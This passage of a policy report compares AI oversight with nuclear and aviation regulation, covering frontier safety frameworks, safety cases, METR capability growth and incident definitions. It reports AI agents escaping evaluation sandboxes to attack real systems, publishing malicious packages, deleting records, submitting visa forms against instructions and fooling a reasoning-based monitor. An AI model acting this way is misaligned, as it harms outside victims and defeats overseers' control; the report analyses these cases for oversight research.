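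OpenAI may well have agreed on a Critical standard internally by then. *Path to Astra* describes many safeguards and concludes that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no standard against which an outsider could check them. A critic had already objected in a 2025 LessWrong essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that this phrase would suit any level of danger. In tests designed to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a large improvement, and other safeguards may stop some of the remaining requests, but without a stated minimum, nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5 per cent is enough.

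The framework also contains a kind of change control. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. It covers smaller updates too if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But OpenAI may need to test an update to learn whether it belongs in this last category. An internal advisory group settles doubtful cases, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

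These problems matter more because the standard can change. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them, although it would have to announce the adjustment, remain more protective than that competitor and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. Outsiders also could not be sure who was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

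Its rival Anthropic had rewritten its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. However, it makes one company's precautions depend on what others are doing, whereas a reactor's design basis does not become weaker because a plant in another country has a worse one.

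Nuclear plant owners also write their own safety analysis reports. Public standards can loosen too. The NRC's chairman says the agency's current proposal will remove ["unnecessary conservatism"](#).

A nuclear plant owner cannot revise the test that its own modification has to pass. The NRC has published a proposal to change the rule, but the existing rule stays in force until the commissioners adopt a new one. An AI developer writes its own framework, so an inspector who checks the developer against it can establish only that the company is following its current policy. The company may have changed that policy because a model was about to breach the old one.

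Developers can reply that nobody in 2025 knew enough to write a permanent standard. That is probably true, and nuclear regulators also rewrote their emergency cooling rules in the early 1970s as they learned more. This is a good reason to allow revisions, but a weaker reason to let the company whose model is under review make them.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use, so no single list has to fit every system. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2024 Buhl and co-authors proposed safety cases for frontier AI but acknowledged that it was largely unclear what they would look like. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers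 at the UK AI Security Institute have drafted templates.

One template is an argument from inability. If a model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack, it is safe in that respect whatever its users want. This is about as close as AI comes to a simple design basis, because a test result can show that the argument no longer holds. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. With Astra, that reasoning no longer held for cybersecurity. Once a model is capable enough, its developer has to argue that its safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are much harder to show than inability.

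Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release, so a model counts as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as firing birds at engine parts, but their safety argument rests on choices they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. For a frontier model, comparable evidence might include what the developer left out of the training data and why it rejected a riskier design. Feakins and colleagues add that advocates justify AI safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries. That record doesn't support the AI version if it omits the methods used there.

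Bloomfield and Rushby favour such cases but want them argued more sceptically. They think that testing a model from the outside, for instance by having people try to provoke failures, gives "very low confidence". They also dislike that developers respond to problems mainly by adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. In their method, reviewers record each doubt about the argument as a "defeater", and the case is unfinished until someone has refuted each one or accepted it as a remaining risk.

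The recorded doubts may be the most useful part for a vigilance institution, because inspectors could return to them whenever the developer changed the model, even without a list of accidents. One recorded doubt might be that the model had recognised an evaluation as a test. The record would still omit problems that nobody had thought of.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, although they accept that a poor one can become mere paperwork. A safety case's value probably depends largely on whether anyone outside the company has the power to reject it.

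### Putting the basis in the surroundings

A better reply from those who favour transfer is to base the analysis on the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. Reactor operators keep a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, within limits that engineers have shown to be safe, without needing to measure everything that happens in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby call the region within such limits a viability domain, and recommend enforcing it with a guard, a relatively simple separate system that checks the main one as it runs.

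For an agent, the limits could cover which files it may open, networks it can reach and tasks it may perform. Inspectors could check these limits without understanding how the model works. Change control would also become practical again, because connecting an agent to a new network is a definite event that can trigger a review, however often the developer replaces the model.

OpenAI moved in this direction in November 2026, when it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the company trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reported that OpenAI has a mechanism for research workloads that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which an outsider could test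 by timing it.

Such limits do not cover every risk. A person can misuse dangerous advice from a model with no network access, and customers want agents with broad permissions because those agents can do more. The more basic question is whether the limits hold.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's limits on its agents failed. The company was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents had to attack software inside a test environment that was supposed to isolate them. The agents got out and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI then rearranged its network boundaries so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a route to the internet. This suggests that one might have been enough before. Limits can also fail through ordinary mistakes, as when Anthropic ran evaluations that were wrongly connected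 to the internet.

Agents trained to find flaws in software may search for flaws in the software that contains them, whereas an earthquake does not seek out a reactor's weakest wall. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's control over every other risk. The closer nuclear precedent is therefore the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defend against. The equivalent for AI would state what abilities a sandbox can contain. It would still have to take the model into account, because a more capable model might exceed those abilities, as a revised earthquake estimate exceeded Callaway's design figure.

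Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company had adequate limits but did not apply them to the evaluation. When it recreated the opportunity in a simulation without those safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it does not show that the new barriers would hold if a model did try to break through. To establish that, someone would have to attack them with the most capable model available, and repeat the test when a stronger one arrived.

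## How quickly does an AI safety assessment go out of date?

How often such a test would need repeating depends on how fast models improve. The most widely quoted measure of this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not its speed. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

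When Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The arithmetic of a yearly review

If a measured capability doubles every d months, then after T months it has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, d, and published estimates vary. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months.

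| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 7 times | 400,000 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | 18 times | 250 million times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 23 times | 1 billion times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times | 2 trillion times |

An inspector who assesses a developer's best model and returns a year later should therefore expect the new best model to have a horizon 3.6 to 17 times as long. Callaway's bent valve arm went undiscovered for about eighteen months, which is longer than the gap between those two visits. The first assessment may still be accurate about the model it covered, but it is a poor guide to what the developer now runs.

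An inspector can also use the formula to choose a review interval. To return before the horizon has grown by a factor of k, she must wait no longer than d × log₂(k). That is between three and six and a half months if she will tolerate a doubling, or between 12 and 27 days if she will tolerate only a 10 per cent increase. Running one time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the stricter rule would keep her testing almost continuously.

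Many countries give each nuclear plant a full safety review about every ten years, so the last column applies the same calculation to a ten-year interval. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Multiplying that by 400,000 gives a task that would occupy one person for roughly 2,400 working years. The bottom row gives more than ten billion working years, which is several million times as long. Nobody could time a person on either task. These figures are not a forecast of AI in 2036, because nobody has grounds for extending the trend that far or, therefore, for deciding today what a review in ten years should check.

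Forecasts over much shorter periods have failed too. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours.

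### When the pace itself changes

The formula assumes that d stays the same. From August to October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence on whether it does. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

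If the pace doubles, the doubling time d halves and the growth factor between two reviews is squared, so an eightfold increase between yearly reviews becomes a 64-fold one. Even during the 11 weeks METR spent on the assessment, a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow by more than half.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". The writer Ramez Naam notes that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and that two economists, Alex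 Imas and Luis Garicano, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The dispute is partly about why Anthropic sped up, but whether it did matters more to an inspector. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If she is right, the disclosure was already out of date when investors read it.

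### Growth in capability is not growth in risk

A more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves, but it may misbehave less often, as OpenAI reported of Astra. The danger also depends heavily on what the model can access, so an eightfold longer horizon does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

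Progress looks more gradual on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, has estimated that the best score rises by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

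Naam mentions a rule of thumb for reconciling the two scales in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Under this rule, five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Fourteen points in a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in the time horizon. The same progress is a straight line on the index chart and an exponential curve on the time horizon chart, and neither chart shows where danger begins.

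Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. From the companies' internal figures, he calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of these lengths are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train. Other abilities may be improving more slowly.

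This is a good reason not to treat the table's multiples as a measure of what agents can do in an office, but a weaker reason to think yearly reviews are frequent enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Even so, an assessor who concluded in March that agents usually fail at such work would have needed to revise that conclusion within seven months.

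### The tests age too

A test is most informative when a model passes some of it and fails the rest. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In January it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest, and METR could say only that the model's time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein insisted the organisation meant its warnings about measurement noise seriously. On 8 May, just over three months after expanding the task set, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

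Replacing the tasks takes longer as models improve, because someone has to find out how long each one takes a person. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. On 20 November, it published results from a new set with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models still have plenty of room to improve. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

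ARC-AGI-3 went out of date even faster. It is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up, its like-for-like measure. Although ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, an argument from inability based on a similar test could have failed just as quickly.

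Developers' choices are one reason assessments go out of date so quickly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that designers treat a benchmark as a one-off instrument, even though its scores go on to influence what companies build. When a benchmark gets attention, developers also put training effort into it, so scores may rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure.

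### What changes when the model does not

An assessment can also go out of date while the model stays the same. On the day Astra scored 62.7 per cent, it scored 99.9 per cent on a second ARC Prize set-up, in which software features designed by OpenAI managed the information the model had in view. An assessor who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better software. New permissions can matter as much, because an agent that was harmless when it could only read files may become harmful once it can send messages or change a company's code.

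Heavier use has a similar effect. iXBT reported that OpenAI's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher each day, up from half a day. If agents still misbehaved at the same rate per working day, OpenAI should expect about eleven times as many incidents. An assessment of the behaviour as "rare" would still be correct about the rate, but would understate how often staff would have to deal with it.

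Much of this use happens before the public sees a model, but assessments often coincide with release. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and its tracker has at times lacked figures for prominent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation. Unreleased models also affect estimates of the pace. Anthropic had estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for an earlier model, and METR's estimate was 1.9, partly because it included newer models that were not yet public. The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

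Version numbers don't help much in deciding when to reassess a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi found the newer model extremely good at hard problems but worse at working out what a user wanted, and prone to going beyond its task. This is one reviewer's opinion, though Altman also said that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to work with.

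### The comparison with aircraft software

Aircraft software also changes often, and regulators do not reassess the whole aircraft each time. Airlines load new navigation data every 28 days, and manufacturers update flight software throughout an aircraft's life. If aviation's institutions can handle these updates, frequent change alone should not stop similar institutions from working for AI.

They cope because engineers can usually show that a change is small. Engineers trace which functions the altered code can affect, repeat the tests for those functions, and rely on partitions that stop a fault in one program from spreading to others. New navigation data, for example, changes the map but not the program that reads it. People sometimes follow this method badly, as Boeing did when it extended MCAS, but they do have a method to follow.

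A developer could show that some changes around an AI model are small. Withdrawing a permission is an easy case, because the agent can then do less. It is harder, but possible, to show this when replacing the software that runs the model. METR did something similar in January, when it moved its evaluations to a new software system. It ran the same tasks on the same five models under both systems and found a statistically significant difference on only three tasks, although two of the models did somewhat better overall on the old system. METR could measure the effect because it kept everything else the same.

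Further training is much harder to treat this way, since nobody can trace in advance which behaviours it will affect. The developer has to test the old and new versions side by side. Similar scores are fair evidence that average performance on the tested tasks has barely changed, but weak evidence about rare behaviour or untested tasks. When a developer announces a new model as a major improvement, it is describing a change large enough that aviation's rules would require a fresh approval.

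## What counts as an AI incident, and how serious was it?

Assessments of AI models go out of date quickly, which makes reports of what goes wrong more important. Somebody has to decide which events to report and how worrying each one is. That is fairly easy after a fatal accident, but most of the events a vigilance institution sees have hurt nobody. The NRC has spent more than forty years learning to grade such events.

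### How the NRC grades an event that hurt nobody

In August 2020 a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. Emergency diesel generators supplied power until operators reconnected the safety equipment to outside power about 25 hours later, and the reactor core was not damaged. The NRC nevertheless calculated that the event had an 8 in 10,000 chance of damaging the core.

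This figure comes from the agency's Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC has a computer model of each plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could end in core damage and a probability for each step. Analysts enter what actually happened as a certainty, give the equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, and add up the sequences that could still have damaged the core. The result is a conditional probability:

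P(core damage | the event and the failures that occurred)

At Duane Arnold, the most likely of these sequences would have started with both diesel generators failing. Two systems that pump water into the reactor would also have failed, and operators would have been unable to restore power within 30 minutes. This sequence accounted for about 35 per cent of the total.

Many faults come to light without any such disturbance, for example when a pump fails a routine test. Analysts then calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. Roughly,

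increase = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a broken pump raises the expected rate of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year, and nobody notices for three months. The added risk is 4 in 100,000 a year for a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally classes an event as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The invented pump fault would therefore be a precursor. Inspectors use a related scale of four colours for violations. Green, the lowest, means an increase of less than one in a million, and all three violations over Callaway's valve were green. The Duane Arnold event was close to being a significant precursor. Slides from the NRC's *Public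 Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave a preliminary figure of one in 1,000, which the final analysis lowered slightly. The event was still the first above one in 10,000 since 2012, according to the NRC's results for the year it happened.

A contractor for the programme fully reviews between 100 and 200 of the plant owners' event reports each year and screens out about 85 per cent of all reports, so that analysts can concentrate on the rest. The analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For instance, if a diesel generator fails its monthly test, it may not have worked since the previous test, and the plant's other generator may have been out of service for maintenance for five days in that period. Neither fact is very alarming alone, but the plant may have had no emergency generator for those five days.

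Downer's doubts about calculated reactor risk apply here too, because the result depends on the plant model being right. However, ranking events takes less accuracy than proving a reactor safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that in 1982 the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39 per cent if another fire disabled as much equipment as the 1975 Browns Ferry fire. Even if the Duane Arnold figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, that event would still rank well below Browns Ferry and well above any green finding.

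### No agreed path to catastrophe

Nobody can do this calculation for an AI incident, because there is no agreed model of how a small failure might lead to a catastrophe. The NRC's analysts at least know that the outcome they want to avoid is a damaged core. In AI, even "loss of control", one of the most feared outcomes, has several meanings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts researchers who picture a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory with others who picture humanity gradually losing power. The early signs of these two outcomes would probably differ, so the two groups may disagree about whether a given event is a precursor.

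Several organisations have proposed ways to rank events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares incidents from 2026 with a set of warning levels, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also distinguishes degrees of loss of control, but concentrates on outside factors, such as where people deploy a system, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute. These proposals may help people sort events consistently, but they do not supply the probabilities an analyst would need to work out how close an event came to disaster. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds even for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

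### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. In one test, a model that was meant to fill out a practice copy of a government form could not use the copy, so it found the real form online and submitted that. The US State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department did not process them because they were all incomplete, and it said the model had not compromised its systems.

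Some basic facts remain uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say which agency received the practice form. Other writers treat the two accounts as the same episode, and they are probably right. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, whereas HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026.

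The bigger disagreement was over how serious this was. Anthropic wrote that these and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Both descriptions are defensible. Twenty incomplete forms are a minor nuisance and seem unlikely to cause anything worse. But *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article relaying Washington Post reporting, adds that an agent submitted a federal form despite instructions not to. If the same tendency led a model with more dangerous tools to override its instructions, the forms could be an early step towards something much worse.

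An NRC analyst rarely has to decide which accident sequence a failure belongs to. A failed diesel generator is part of the sequence that ends in a blackout, even if no storm threatened the power supply that day. For the visa forms, people first have to agree on the sequence, if there is one.

The same disclosure included a false tip that a Claude model submitted to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The website's spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. To grade the tip as a precursor, an analyst would need to know how often such filters fail and how often false tips mislead detectives, and could at least estimate both. It is much harder to judge whether the tip was also a step towards losing control of AI.

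### Four official definitions

Legislators and agencies have had to define AI incidents before this question was settled. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The act has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents".

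The newest definition comes from voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance defines an "SI control incident", which this report shortens to "control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

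| Source | What counts | Do the visa applications qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
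| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California, following amendments | No |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Almost certainly not |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight | Probably |

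The three laws mostly define an incident by the harm it causes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its deception clause is an exception because it can apply before anyone is hurt, but nothing published about the visa forms suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in 2025. It included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The visa forms could easily meet the first condition. To meet the second, somebody would have to show how the forms made a catastrophe more likely, and there is no agreed way to do that.

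The October guidance avoids this problem because its test is what the agent did to its operator's limits, so an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. The model was supposed to stay within a practice environment but crossed into a live government process. The main doubt is whether 20 incomplete forms were "significant".

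An event that was not a control incident may still be a near miss, which the guidance defines as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This definition is broader than the nuclear one, which covers events that could have caused serious harm, because it also covers events that could only have led to a harmless incident. A broad definition suits an industry that doesn't yet know which small failures matter, but it will also include many trivial events, and the guidance provides no equivalent of the NRC's calculation for ranking them.

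### Why did Claude attack real companies?

Applying the agencies' definition also requires knowing why an agent acted. According to the National Law Review, the agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. Four break-ins by Claude models show how hard it can be to establish the cause.

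All four occurred during cybersecurity evaluations that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and each model broke into real systems.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable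 to abort its task and then broke into outside systems.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July 2026 and found the fourth, from January, when it later searched its records again. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. On that account, the main fault was the open connection.

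In September, Anthropic revised this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now attributed the attacks to two kinds of misbehaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

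The change came from a closer study of the three cases disclosed in July. Anthropic's researchers mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning, but they also ran experiments. They restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its attack and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the attack, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real.

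By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. These similar accidents therefore seem to have had at least partly different causes, even though the same faulty connection made them all possible.

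The two explanations can both be true, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But the explanations call for different remedies and imply different levels of danger. An operator can fix a faulty connection in one place, whereas a model that reasons in a biased way may do so wherever people use it. Anthropic thinks behaviour like this is unlikely in ordinary use, however.

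The revised explanation is not final either. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, its evidence from inside the models was weak, and it has an interest in how the public understands these events. But that interest seems to favour the July explanation, which was more flattering, so the company's decision to replace it makes the revised explanation somewhat more credible.

Callaway's staff were also mistaken at first about why their valve was leaking. They learned the cause when they opened it and saw the bent arm. Anthropic's investigators had no equivalent part to inspect, and their most detailed evidence was reasoning written by the model under investigation. One of the company's automated monitors also relied on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it raised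 no alarm.

The Opus 4.7 case also makes "uninstructed" look less precise. Anthropic had told the model to break into a computer belonging to an organisation with a particular name, and none of the four prompts stated which systems were off limits. The attack on the real company probably still counts, because the agencies' definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits, but people will have to judge what the implicit ones were.

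In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objects that the definition leaves out actions caused by hidden instructions or a deliberately corrupted model. The distinction makes little immediate difference to a company whose records an agent has deleted. Hoefer defends it because an event in which somebody is trying to make the model misbehave has different lessons from one in which nobody is. That is a good reason to separate the two in a final report, but the distinction works less well as a test of whether to report at all, because the people deciding may not know the cause for weeks.

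The three laws treat these attacks almost the same as the visa forms. According to Anthropic's published account, nobody was injured and no model tried to conceal what it had done, so the PyPI attack apparently would not have been a critical safety incident in California either. The EU's voluntary code of practice does ask developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. On the NRC's scale, by contrast, events that nobody outside a plant would have noticed differ by factors of thousands.

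### Are the definitions converging?

Defenders of transfer can reply that the older industries also took decades to settle their categories. Countries adopted common standards for investigating aircraft accidents in 1951, more than thirty years after the first regular airlines. The NRC set up its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and published its first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC developed its screening criteria in 1988 and has changed them since. Some plant models left out earthquakes until December 2017, and most still omit fires and floods inside the plant. Analysts began to consider high winds when assessing degraded equipment only in 2020.

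By that standard, definitions of AI incidents are developing quickly. New York moved its law's wording closer to California's before the law took effect. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guidance, perhaps with one part for cyberattacks involving AI systems and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May NIST workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them. The National Law Review expects the October definitions to spread through contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, even though the guidance is voluntary.

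People still disagree about what counts as one incident. Anthropic treats four separate runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as a single incident. The executive writing in TechRadar found about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, but estimated the true number at more than 80. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises a related set of draft EU guidelines, for high-risk AI systems, for assuming that each incident involves one system failing once. Several systems may cause harm together, or many small events may add up. The NRC analyses overlapping faults together, and that practice would be worth copying.

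Agreement on vocabulary therefore seems achievable within a few years, but agreement on severity looks much further off. The NRC could keep improving its severity calculation for decades because the plants changed little and the outcome to avoid was still core damage. Any model of how an AI failure could lead to catastrophe would have to be updated for systems whose abilities change several times a year.

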